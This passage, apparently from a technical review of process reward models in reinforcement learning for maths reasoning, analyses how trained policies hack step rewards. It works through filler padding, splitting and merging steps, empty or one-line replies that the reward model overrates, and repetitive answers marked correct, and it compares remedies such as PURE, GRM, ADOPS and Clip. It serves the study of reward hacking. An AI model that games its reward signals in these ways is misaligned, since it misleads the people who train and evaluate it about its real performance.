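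Zhang and colleagues do not set the potential to zero at the end of the solution, so the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy does not hold. The rewards add up to $\log S(T)$, where $T$ is the last step and $\log S(T)$ is the reward model's estimate of the log probability that the whole solution is right. In runs without a success reward, this sum is the intended target, and there is no original reward whose best policy needs to be preserved.

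A score from 0 to 1, based on repeated word sequences, measured repetition during training. The score approached its maximum with both an ordinary PRM and a reward model that learns to rank neighbouring steps, but not with the conditional model. Without any success reward, training with the conditional model reached 77.8% on the 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary PRM and 76.2% for the success reward alone.

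The conditional reward did not seem to discourage checking. Phrases such as "rethink" and "let's check" became more frequent per thousand tokens as accuracy rose, but hardly increased under the other two reward models. Counting phrases is a weak test, though, because a policy can write "let's check" without checking anything.

### Credit only for a new maximum

Some designs reward a step when the policy becomes more confident in the right answer, but do not penalise it when confidence falls. This recreates the bicycle problem, because a policy could lower its confidence and raise it again for repeated reward. Li and colleagues avoid this by giving credit only when confidence rises above its highest earlier level. They measure confidence as $\ell_k$, the average log probability per token that the policy gives to the known answer after reading the first $k$ steps. The credit for step $k$ is

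$$\Delta_k = \max\left(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\right)$$

where $\ell_0$ is the policy's confidence after reading only the question. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones for a solution whose confidence falls at the second step and recovers at the third.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (−3.0 at the start) | −2.0 | −2.5 | −2.0 | −1.2 | |
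| Every change | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Rises only | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Rises above the earlier maximum | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

If the policy repeated the fall and recovery, the "rises only" rule would give it another 0.5 each time. Under the rule of Li and colleagues, the credits always add up to the highest confidence reached minus the confidence at the start:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k = \max_{0 \le k \le K} \ell_k - \ell_0$$

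Repetition cannot increase the sum beyond that total rise. But the rule gives no credit for repairing a mistake until confidence passes its old maximum. In the table, step 3 earns nothing, even if it corrects an error in step 2.

The policy also has little control over the number of steps. Software cuts the solution into at most 25 pieces of about 350 tokens, each ending at the next line break, so writing more line breaks does not create more opportunities for credit. The bound on the sum applies to the credits but not to the final training signal, because Li and colleagues subtract a length penalty from the credits and normalise the results within each group before training.

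To test whether the credits identify useful steps, they deleted steps from 570 correct solutions and had the model continue without them. Deleting a high-credit step lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for a random step and 1.3 for a low-credit one. But on hard problems, a step can help even if it barely increases the policy's immediate confidence in the answer. In another test, when the chance of success before a step was below 25%, adding a low-credit step raised that chance by 14 points, compared with 29 for a high-credit step.

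Training results are consistent with the deletion test. Before this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 42.3% accuracy across six benchmarks and wrote 9,988 tokens per solution. With the success reward and step credits, it reached 45.7% and wrote 6,613 tokens. Adding the length penalty, which falls mainly on steps that contribute little, gave 46.5% and 4,367 tokens. Li and colleagues did not compare the running maximum with ordinary differences, so the effect of that rule alone is unknown.

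### Subtracting the average step reward

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapt two methods that turn almost any step rewards into a form that preserves the best policy. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) is the simpler one. For a solution with $K$ steps and no discounting, it subtracts the solution's average step reward from each step's reward:

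$$F'_k = F_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} F_i$$

The new rewards always add up to zero, so a solution's total return equals its success reward. The table applies GRM to a correct solution with three steps and a wrong one with ten, using Gao and colleagues' weights of 1 for step scores and 5 for success.

| | Right, three steps | Wrong, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.93 nine times, then 0.20 |
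| Average score | 0.767 | 0.857 |
| GRM rewards | 0.133, 0.033, −0.167 | 0.073 nine times, then −0.657 |
| Total return, raw scores | 7.30 | 8.57 |
| Total return, GRM | 5.00 | 0.00 |

The raw scores rank the wrong solution first, and GRM reverses the order. Length normalisation still rewards each solution with its average score, while GRM leaves no reward from the scores. A padded solution with the right answer would also total 5, so GRM removes the reward for padding without favouring shorter solutions.

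GRM's adjusted step scores sum to zero over the whole solution, but PPO credits each step only with the rewards from that step onward. This can reward padding, because later steps change the average that GRM subtracts from earlier ones. In the three-step solution, the return from the third step is 5 − 0.167 = 4.83. If the policy then adds three filler steps scored 0.95, the average rises to 0.858. The third step now receives −0.258 and each filler step receives 0.092, which raises the return from the third step to 5.02. The first two steps lose what the later ones gain, but a PPO update for the third step does not include that loss. Crediting every step with the solution's total return would prevent this, but the step scores would then have no influence. This problem follows from the formulas, and Forbes and colleagues do not discuss it.

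### Keeping wrong answers below right ones

Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), the other method, leaves the step rewards alone unless they threaten to put a wrong solution above a right one. Let $X$ be the sum of a solution's step rewards and $B$ the largest such sum available for the same question, or zero if that is higher. With a success reward of 1, ADOPS adds

$$\begin{cases} \max(0,\; B - X) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \min(0,\; 1 + B - X - \epsilon) & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

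where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The full version makes this correction at every step, using the sum of rewards from that step onward.

A right solution has a total of at least $B + 1$, and a wrong one has at most $B + 1 - \epsilon$. For the two solutions in the table, $B$ is 8.57. The right solution's step rewards rise from 2.30 to 8.57, and the success reward brings its total to 9.57. The wrong solution's total stays at 8.57, so it ranks below the right one.

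ADOPS leaves some incentive to pad wrong solutions, because those with more well-scored steps still earn more reward, up to the limit. A policy that rarely solves a problem could therefore keep learning to write longer wrong solutions, even though a correct one would earn the most.

### Delta on the VersaPRM data

Forbes and colleagues tested these methods on about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 questions from VersaPRM, a dataset that covers many subjects besides mathematics. Each solution's answer is known to be right or wrong, and each step is labeled 1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor. For each question, they found the highest total reward any solution received, then counted the right solutions that fell below it and the wrong ones that matched it. The table gives these counts as percentages of all solutions.

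| Reward | Right, ranked best | Right, not ranked best | Wrong, ranked best | Wrong, not ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original step labels | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| GRM | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
| ADOPS | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |

GRM and ADOPS ranked every right solution best and no wrong solution best. With the original labels, 86% of right solutions were not ranked best. Most of these may have ranked below another right solution rather than a wrong one, since a right solution also counts as "not ranked best" if a longer right one has a higher sum. Favouring the longer right solution is still a bias towards length, but it is less harmful than favouring a wrong one.

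Delta has four times as many wrong solutions ranked best as the original labels do, which makes it look worse than no remedy. The comparison is less damaging than it appears, because Delta produces many ties. Its total depends only on the first step's label and the final answer. For solutions with at least two steps and a success reward of 1, there are just four possible totals:

- 2 for a right answer with a good first step
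- 1 for a wrong answer with a good first step
- 0 for a right answer with a poor first step
- −1 for a wrong answer with a poor first step

Under Delta, when a question has no right solution with a good first step, all the wrong solutions with a good first step tie for first place. Ties are rarer under the original labels. Among the solutions ranked best, 30% were wrong under the original labels and 21% under Delta.

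Many of Delta's errors probably come from questions for which the dataset has no right solution. About 11,300 wrong solutions ranked best, but only about 500 right ones did not. If a wrong solution outranks the right solutions to its question, those right solutions are among the 500, so this can happen in at most about 500 questions. With about 15 solutions each, those questions could contain only about 7,000 wrong solutions. Most of the remaining thousands must tie with right solutions or belong to questions that have none.

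The scale of the rewards matters too. In the VersaPRM test, a right answer with a poor first step can lose to a wrong answer with a good one because the step labels run from −1 to 1 and the success reward is only 1. Gao and colleagues used scores between 0 and 1 and a success reward of 5, so under Delta a right solution always has a higher total than a wrong one. The test correctly shows that Delta has no general guarantee, but it is weak evidence of how often Delta would fail with their weights.

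### Where the guarantee stops

The VersaPRM solutions were already written, and no policy had been trained to maximize the rewards. The three-page abstract by Forbes and colleagues reports no training run, so it does not show whether GRM or ADOPS prevents padding in practice or improves accuracy.

A correct proof that shaping keeps the best policy best does not guarantee that training will find that policy. The policy that learned to write "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" got stuck at a reward below the best available. Rescaling can also stop extra rewards from cancelling, as in the GRPO experiments on household tasks, where agents collapsed even though their extra rewards largely cancelled before rescaling.

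Potential-based rewards can slow learning as well as speed it up. Ng and colleagues suggested using the best achievable return from each state as the potential, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, warn that a poorly designed potential can hurt training. They use the agent's current estimate of the best return instead, multiplied by a scale $\eta$, and update it as the agent learns. Their proof that learning converges requires

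$$-1 < \eta < \frac{1 - \gamma}{1 + \gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. In experiments on 40 Atari games, the best overall scale was about 2, far outside the range the proof covers.

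## Scoring a solution by its worst step

Clip, Delta and the shaping methods change the rewards for individual steps, and training then adds up the new rewards. Process-sUpervised Reinforcement lEarning (PURE), which *Stop Summation* presented at NeurIPS 2025, replaces this sum with a return that depends on the lowest score in the rest of the solution.

The idea comes from how researchers use process reward models (PRMs) to choose among finished solutions. They often rank each solution by its lowest step score, because one wrong step can make a solution wrong no matter how many other steps are correct. Reinforcement learning normally adds the step scores instead, which *Stop Summation* identifies as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs.

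Multiplying the step scores is another common way to rank solutions. In an earlier blog post about PURE, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for not using the product as a return. Their PRM can give negative scores, so two wrong steps scored −0.5 and −0.4 would multiply to +0.2. The product also shrinks towards zero in long solutions. Thirty steps that each score 0.95 multiply to 0.21.

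### The return formula

Let $w$ be the step with the lowest score in a solution of $K$ steps. The return from step $k$ is

$$G_k = \begin{cases} \min(r_k, \ldots, r_K) & \text{if } k \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } k > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return. The earlier steps get this score because they led the policy to the worst step. Later steps get a return of zero because they cannot change the minimum score.

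Suppose the four steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7. The table compares the returns under the two rules.

| Step | PRM score | Return, summed | Return, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Summing the scores gives even the wrong step a positive return, because the next step's score outweighs the wrong step's negative score. Adding five filler steps scored 0.9 raises the sum for the whole solution from 1.9 to 6.4 but leaves the minimum at −0.5, which the policy can raise only by improving or removing the worst step.

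The formula works less well when every score is positive. Suppose the first two steps of a solution score 0.95 and 0.80, and the policy has one step left to write. If the last step scores 0.90, it comes after the worst step and has a return of 0. If it scores 0.70, it becomes the worst step and has a return of 0.70. The weaker step therefore gets more credit, even though it reduces the solution's lowest score. This follows from the formula, but *Stop Summation* does not discuss it. The problem does not arise when the weaker step has a negative score, as a clearly wrong step should.

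### Getting a minimum out of a sum

Standard training code adds up rewards, and PURE keeps that code. Before the addition, it multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

$$r_k^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_k$$

The weights add up to 1, like the outputs of the softmax function that language models use to turn numbers into probabilities. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the weights favour the lowest score. As $T$ approaches zero, the worst step's weight approaches 1, so the weighted sum approaches the lowest score. *Stop Summation* used $T = 0.1$.

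The next table shows the total for the four-step solution before and after the policy adds five filler steps scored 0.9.

| Rule | Original | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.90 | 6.40 |
| Weighted sum, $T = 1$ | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Weighted sum, $T = 0.1$ | −0.50 | −0.50 |

At $T = 1$, padding still raises the weighted sum. At $T = 0.1$, it has no visible effect here because the worst step scores far below the rest. When the scores are close together, padding raises the sum slightly even at $T = 0.1$. For example, three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a weighted sum of 0.74, and adding five filler steps with scores of 0.9 raises it to 0.79. More of this filler would bring the sum closer to 0.9 but never above it, because the sum is a weighted average of the scores.

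*Stop Summation* illustrates the weighting with the wrong solution discussed earlier, in which three high-scoring thinking steps precede six solution steps. With the weighted scores, all nine returns are negative, and the first wrong step has the lowest, −0.32. This example uses $T = 1$, but at the training value of 0.1, the first five steps would all have a return of about −0.66. The thinking steps would then receive as large a penalty as the first error, which is also a drawback of using a success reward.

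### Training on 8,000 problems

The experiments used about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems and three models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The researchers trained their own PRM on PRM800K's human labels. It had the best score among the PRMs they compared on ProcessBench, a test of locating the first error in a solution. But on the part of Song and colleagues' benchmark that covers redundant and circular reasoning, it scored 52.2, close to the 50 expected from guessing. If PURE resists padding, this is therefore due more to its use of the minimum than to the PRM's ability to recognise filler.

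With summed scores, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at about training step 25 (each training step is one update of the policy). By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. The collapse occurred both when no problems had known answers and when a tenth of them did. Runs that used the minimum step score instead remained stable for more than 200 training steps.

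The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks. In the last column, every problem has step scores, and a tenth also have a success reward of 1 for a right answer.

| Model | Untrained | Success reward alone | PURE, no known answers | PURE, a tenth with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

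PURE did about as well without any known answers as the success reward did with all of them. Adding a few answers gave the best result on every model.

These figures come from the best checkpoint saved during each run. This hides any later collapse, and if the researchers picked checkpoints by their benchmark scores, it also makes the results look better than a fresh test would. The 53.3% also depends heavily on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Accuracy on it rose from 60.0% with the success reward alone to 82.5%, a difference of nine problems, which accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points by which the average improved. On the other four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averages 45.3% with the success reward, 45.4% with PURE and no known answers, and 46.0% with PURE and a tenth of the known answers. The gains on the other two models are spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

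PURE also learned faster, reaching the same accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH in about 30% as many training steps as the success reward needed. This comparison leaves out the time spent running the PRM. In Ding and colleagues' system, a PRM made each training step about 1.7 times as long. At that rate, PURE would still need about half as much time as training with the success reward.

Temperature affected accuracy somewhat. On Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 45.6% at $T = 0.1$ and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1.0. However, this comparison may be mislabeled. It is labeled as covering runs with some known answers, but its scores at $T = 0.1$ match those of the main run without known answers on every benchmark.

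Most PURE runs used RLOO, which compares each solution with the average of the others in its group, but versions based on GRPO and on PPO's advantage estimation performed similarly. The GRPO version normalised success rewards and step rewards separately, so its performance does not show that PURE would be stable if the rewards were combined before normalisation.

### Whether summation is the cause

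The comparison at step 25 is good evidence against summed scores, because the two runs used the same PRM and problems and differed only in how they computed the return. But the harm appeared when known answers were scarce, and summing made little difference when every problem had one. According to the project's training records, *Logs of PURE*, training with summed scores was stable when all 8,000 problems had known answers, and it reached an average of 51.2%, compared with 50.9% for the minimum.

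Gao and colleagues' policy collapsed under summed scores even though every problem had a known answer. The collapse may have happened because their PRM's scores could not fall below zero, so every extra step added to the return. PURE's PRM can give negative scores, so a nonsense step can lower the sum. Neither group tested this explanation.

The same logs include runs with different numbers of known answers. Runs using the minimum averaged 48.3% with 80 answers, 53.3% with 800 and 50.9% with 8,000. Without AMC23, the averages are 44.1%, 46.0% and 45.6%. The larger differences between these runs may therefore be due to chance, and they are weak evidence that a tenth is the best share.

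The conditional reward model of Zhang and colleagues is further evidence that adding up step rewards does not by itself cause the problem. Training adds up this model's step rewards, but none of them can exceed zero. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this model and with PURE, and the table shows the accuracy on two benchmarks.

| Method | MATH, 500 problems | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
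| PURE, no success reward | 76.0% | 36.7% |
| Conditional rewards, no success reward | 77.8% | 39.3% |
| PURE with success reward | 82.4% | 41.3% |
| Conditional rewards with success reward | 80.4% | 42.1% |

PURE did slightly worse without a success reward, and neither method was clearly better with one. Both sets of results fit better with the view that adding scores risks reward hacking when filler steps can earn positive scores and few known answers are available to correct the policy. If summation itself caused the hacking, the conditional model would be an odd exception.

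### Three ways the policy still cheated

Even with solutions scored by their worst step, every run that relied on the PRM alone ended in reward hacking. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this happened at training step 270, when the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Across its experiments, *Stop Summation* describes three patterns of reward hacking, each with a different cause.

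The pattern of thinking without solving, described earlier, arose under summed scores because the PRM rated thinking steps above attempts at a solution. In one example, the policy had to find the sum of the reciprocals of $\cos^2 10^\circ$, $\sin^2 20^\circ$ and $\sin^2 40^\circ$, which is exactly 12. It wrote seven steps, each with a heading, about which identities to use and how to combine the terms, but never calculated anything. Scoring a solution by its minimum step score removes the reward for adding more such steps, but a solution made only of high-scoring thinking steps would still score high.

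The policy learned to write solutions as one giant step by avoiding the double line breaks that separate steps. The cause was the step-level baseline described earlier, which subtracted the average reward per step in the group's other solutions from each step's reward. If that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total reward of 0.6, the one with two steps keeps 0.4, while the one with ten steps falls to −0.4.

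One such solution was for a problem that asks for the median to the base of an isosceles triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. The policy placed the triangle's corners in positions that contradict these lengths and answered √545, about 23.3, instead of 30. The PRM could give only one score to the entire text, so it could not mark the step where the error began. *Stop Summation* fixed the bias with a per-token baseline, so dividing the same text into fewer steps no longer reduces the amount subtracted.

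Scoring by the minimum also somewhat encourages solutions with fewer steps. Adding a step can lower a solution's minimum score but cannot raise it, apart from the small effect of the weighting. If a PRM wrongly gives a very low score to 3% of sound steps, a ten-step solution has a 26% chance of containing at least one such score, and a thirty-step solution has a 60% chance.

In runs without known answers, the policy most often ended up writing replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect whether anything follows. If the reply has only one step, that step's score is also the minimum. *Stop Summation* considers this failure inevitable with current PRMs of this kind, and suggests adding some known answers or using PRMs that write out an assessment before giving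 a score.

### Repetitive answers marked correct

Rewarding correct answers on a few problems did not always prevent training from collapsing. In one run on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers kept the success reward for a tenth of the problems and doubled the PRM's rewards. Training went well until step 360, even though wrong solutions were already longer and more repetitive than right ones.

At step 361, some solutions that the answer checker marked correct became highly repetitive and reached the length limit. Accuracy and rewards collapsed by step 365. The success reward gives the same credit to every token in a correct solution, including the repeated text, so training on these solutions reinforced repetition. According to *Stop Summation*, the PRM did not counteract this because its training data lacked such repetition.

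Scoring a solution by its worst step does little to discourage repeated steps. If the repeated steps score higher than the worst step, they don't change the minimum score, so the success reward can reinforce them without any penalty to counter it.

The researchers then tried giving no success reward to correct solutions that were highly repetitive, measuring repetition by identical stretches of text. Training still collapsed, because the policy learned to repeat content in different words. Since this experiment doubled the PRM's rewards, it does not show how often the problem would occur with the usual weights.

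### Later tests of the minimum

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, reused PURE's code with two new PRMs. Both started from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and learned from the PRM800K solutions. One used the human labels, while the other learned without labels to predict where a language model would place the first error. The researchers ran each combination of policy and reward three times.

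With the PRM trained on human labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began hacking the reward in fewer than 50 updates. It eventually wrote empty or very short replies, which still received a reward of about 0.65 from the PRM. Adding known answers for a tenth of the data did not reliably help, and in one run on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, hacking began earlier with them than without. This weakens the original conclusion that a small share of known answers is enough.

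The PRM trained without labels gave very different results under the same minimum. Both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training with no signs of hacking, even without known answers. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 82.9% on the 500-problem MATH subset, compared with 80.1% for the success reward alone. But on Qwen2.5-7B, the policy eventually learned to write one safe sentence and stop. Stable training therefore depends on more than the minimum, and a policy can still exploit the kinds of short reply that the PRM overrates.

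The effect of using the minimum is clearer in a test on medical questions. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice questions without known answers. They compared two rewards, a solution's lowest step score and its average step score, and kept everything else the same. Training with the lowest score raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points over the untrained model. With the average, accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model, while the reward approached its maximum of 1.0.

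Averaging the step scores has the same weakness as length normalisation, because good steps can dilute a bad one. When the lowest step score was used instead, the reward levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75, which suggests that the policy had not found an easy way to get high scores from the PRM.

Fan and colleagues also gave zero reward to any reply from which a program could not extract an answer. Without this rule, training could favour high-scoring reasoning that never reaches an answer. The rule doesn't check whether the answer is right, so it needs no known correct answers. Their method gives the whole solution a single reward, which avoids the problem in PURE's formula where a weaker final step can receive more credit than a better one.

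### Compared with Clip

Clip and the minimum both penalise bad steps and give nothing for extra good ones. Clip counts every step that scores below its threshold and never gives a positive step reward, while the minimum counts only the worst step and can give a positive reward. The table applies both rules to PRM scores between 0 and 1, with a Clip threshold of 0.7 and no success reward.

| Solution | Step scores | Clip | Minimum |
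|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Sound, padded | the same, plus five at 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 |
| One bad step | 0.95, 0.20, 0.90 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| Three bad steps | 0.95, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | −1.5 | 0.20 |
| Overrated one-line reply | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

Clip penalises every step that scores below its threshold, so it distinguishes one bad step from three. Under the minimum, once a solution contains a very bad step, further mistakes add a penalty only if they score even lower. This helps when the policy needs several low-scoring steps to repair an error. Clip penalises each of those steps, but the minimum adds no penalty for them unless they score lower than the error itself.

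The minimum is also more sensitive to a single mistake by the PRM. If the PRM gives one sound step a score of 0.20, Clip with a threshold of 0.7 subtracts 0.5, which is small compared with the reward of 5 that Gao and colleagues give for a right answer. Under the minimum, that one score becomes the step reward for the entire solution. But the minimum needs no threshold, and it distinguishes a solution whose weakest step scores 0.75 from one whose weakest step scores 0.95, whereas Clip at 0.7 treats the two alike.

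PURE is vulnerable without known answers because scoring a solution by its worst step gives the one-line reply a higher reward than the sound solution. Clip ranks the two equally, but it would still rank the reply above an honest attempt with one low-scoring step. Gao and colleagues had a known answer for every training problem, which discourages such replies, whereas most of PURE's training problems had none. Clip's stable results therefore do not show that it would have remained stable under the conditions in which PURE failed.

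## Exploits that survive a bound

A bound on the step rewards limits the reward a solution can receive, but a policy can still increase its reward within that limit without solving more problems. It can change the number of steps in its solution or write text that the process reward model (PRM) scores too highly.

### Splitting easy work into more steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a PRM's judgments without using any known answers. Their PRM is a 14-billion-parameter language model that writes a short assessment of each step, accepts or rejects the step, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards combines the verdict with the share of accepted steps:

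$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps, $k$ is the number the PRM accepts, and $y$ is 1 if the verdict is favourable and 0 if not. No solution can earn more than 1, however long it is.

Suppose three of a solution's four steps are right, so the share of correct steps is 0.75. If the policy splits each right step into four smaller ones, twelve of thirteen steps are right and the share rises to 0.92. The mistake is still there, but the step part of the reward rises from 0.30 to 0.37, and approaches 0.40 with finer splitting. The policy can raise its reward this way unless the solution has no rejected steps.

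GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so even a gain of 0.07, compared with 0.6 for a favourable verdict, can produce a large advantage. Suppose the PRM rejects all four solutions in a group, and three of them earn 0.30 while the one with split steps earns 0.37. The split solution then has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58. A success reward would give exactly the same advantages to a group with one right solution and three wrong ones. On problems the policy cannot yet solve, splitting steps could therefore produce as strong a signal as solving the problem. This follows from the formulas, and Rahman and colleagues did not test it separately.

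In training, the reward and the number of steps rose together. One problem was to find the sum of all bases $b$ above 9 for which $17_b$ divides $97_b$. The policy solved it in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, with the right answer of 70 both times. Converting the two numbers to base 10 took three steps in the early solution and ten in the later one, which used separate steps to state that each is a number in base $b$.

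The longer solution also mistakenly lists 14 among the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16, then discards it two steps later. If the PRM rejected the step with this mistake, the reward would fall by about 0.01. One rejected step in the 19-step version would lower the reward by twice as much.

### Four ways to use the same PRM

Rahman and colleagues compared this reward with three others that use the same PRM. The table gives average accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH and on AIME 2024 and 2025.

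| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 29.67% |
| Success reward, with known answers | 38% |
| PRM's final verdict only | 41.13% |
| Verdict and share of accepted steps | Lowest of the four PRM designs |
| Verdict and step rewards divided by the number of steps | 41.19% |
| Selective Advantage | 44.0% |

Using the verdict alone worked about as well as adding divided step rewards, and better than adding the share of accepted steps. Only Selective Advantage gained noticeably from the step judgments. Its lead of about three points is uncertain because each AIME has 30 problems and one problem is worth 1.1 points in this average.

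Selective Advantage gives every step the advantage that GRPO calculates from the verdict, then sets it to zero wherever the PRM's judgment of the step disagrees. A step is therefore rewarded only if the PRM accepts it and the solution's advantage is positive, and penalized only if the PRM rejects it and the advantage is negative.

The number of steps does not appear in this rule, yet it grew even more sharply than when the reward was the share of accepted steps. Rahman and colleagues trace the growth to the PRM, which judges long solutions poorly and rejects few of their steps. A long wrong solution therefore avoids most of its penalty, because if the PRM rejects one step out of 39, the other 38 are not penalized. Leaving the step count out of a reward formula does not prevent this growth if the PRM's accuracy depends on the count.

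The growth occurred in runs without a step penalty, so the 44.0% accuracy presumably comes from a run that had one. Rahman and colleagues say step penalties prevent both this growth and the opposite exploit, in which the policy merges its steps. But their formulas for the four rewards include no step penalty, so it is unclear how large the penalty was and how much of the accuracy depends on it.

### Putting the whole solution into one step

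Dividing each step's reward by the number of steps caused the merging. Rahman and colleagues adapted this design from an earlier system, TANGO. Each step of a $K$-step solution earns $1/K$ if the PRM accepts it and $-1/K$ if not. The step rewards add up to at most 1, so padding a sound solution with more steps doesn't increase its total reward.

A solution with ten accepted steps earns 0.1 per step, while a solution written as one accepted step earns 1 for that step. The totals are equal, but the normalisation that follows treats every step in the group as a separate item. If these two solutions made up the whole group, the average over their eleven steps would be 0.18, with the ten small rewards below it and the single large one far above it. After rescaling, the one-step solution has a step advantage of +3.16, and each step of the other solution has −0.32. Since a step's credit includes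 all later steps, the first of the ten ends up with −3.16.

These step advantages make up a fifth of the final advantage, and the verdict supplies the rest. When the PRM accepts both solutions, they get the same verdict, so the step advantages alone determine which one training reinforces. This calculation may explain why the policy learned to put entire solutions between a single pair of step tags. The PRM still tried to read the text as several steps, but it usually accepted the opening part, which was enough to keep the policy's step reward positive. In PURE, the policy also merged its steps, but the step-level baseline was the cause.

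Merging can occur without a PRM at all. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Length*, wanted to shorten the solutions of models that reason at great length. They treated each paragraph as a step and penalised every paragraph beyond the smallest number in any right solution to the same question. For a right solution with $S$ paragraphs, where the smallest number is $S^*$, the reward is

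$$R = 1 - 0.01\,(S - S^*)$$

A wrong solution loses the same amount for extra paragraphs but gains nothing for being short.

At first the policy dropped redundant paragraphs, and its solutions became shorter. Later it merged several steps into one paragraph, so paragraphs grew longer while the total length levelled off. If the shortest correct solution has five paragraphs, a solution with eight loses 0.03 in reward, but the policy can avoid this penalty by joining three pairs of paragraphs without removing any words.

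Wu and colleagues dealt with this by ending training when the solutions stopped getting shorter. On the 500-problem MATH subset, their 7-billion-parameter model reached 92.0% accuracy with an average of 1,353 tokens, compared with 91.8% and 4,053 tokens before training. Early stopping worked because the useful change came before the merging, but the incentive to merge remained. When the penalty was ten times larger, the policy turned to merging sooner and its final solutions were longer.

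### Who decides where a step ends

Splitting and merging steps both work because the policy writes the separators between steps. If the reward depends on the number of steps, the policy can change the reward by adding or removing separators, without changing the mathematics.

A step count that works well before training may stop working once it affects the reward. Wu and colleagues used the number of paragraphs as their count. They tested it on 2,000 solutions from an untrained policy and found a correlation of 0.66 with the number of steps counted by Google's Gemini 2.5. That policy had not yet been trained on a reward that used the paragraph count. They also tried dividing solutions into sentences, cutting them at words such as "wait" and "however", and joining paragraphs with similar content. Paragraphs gave the best balance of accuracy and length, but all of these units depend on text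 that the policy writes.

Liu and colleagues encountered step splitting in their method, which uses the PRM only to find the first mistake in a wrong solution. They ask the policy to label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and their software identifies steps only by those labels. In a simple version of the method, before the group average is subtracted, each token in a correct solution gets a credit of 1, and each token before the first wrong step in a wrong solution gets 0.5. The credit for each token before the first wrong step can't exceed 0.5, but the policy can increase the number of such tokens.

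Suppose a 200-token step has 150 tokens of sound algebra followed by an error. If the policy writes this as a single step, none of the 200 tokens receive credit. If it puts the algebra under its own step labels, those 150 tokens receive credit, even though the error is unchanged. The policy learned to write many more steps. In one published example about composing two linear functions, it took 26 steps to reach the answer, while a policy trained with the revised method took four steps and a final line.

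The revised method withholds credit from a stretch of text just before the wrong step, equal in length to the question. If the question is 100 tokens long, small steps within 100 tokens before the error earn no credit, so splitting steps there gains nothing. Small steps further back still earn credit, so the change should weaken the incentive to split steps without removing it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method still depends on the labels.

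Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 33.7% accuracy on eight benchmarks with the success reward alone, 34.4% with the simple method and 35.4% with the revised one. Withholding credit from the last 200 tokens gave 34.9%, and withholding it from a stretch equal to a tenth of the solution gave 34.5%. Splitting steps can therefore add unnecessary text and lose part of the available improvement without ruining accuracy, whereas Gao and colleagues saw a collapse with raw step scores.

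The remedies from earlier sections differ in how well they resist these changes. The next table compares them on a solution with three correct steps followed by a wrong one, where the PRM scores a correct step 1 and a wrong step 0. It gives the total step reward before any change, after the policy splits the correct steps into twelve, and after the policy merges all four steps into one that the PRM mistakenly scores 1.

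| Rule | Original | Right steps split | Merged, error overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Share of right steps | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1 |
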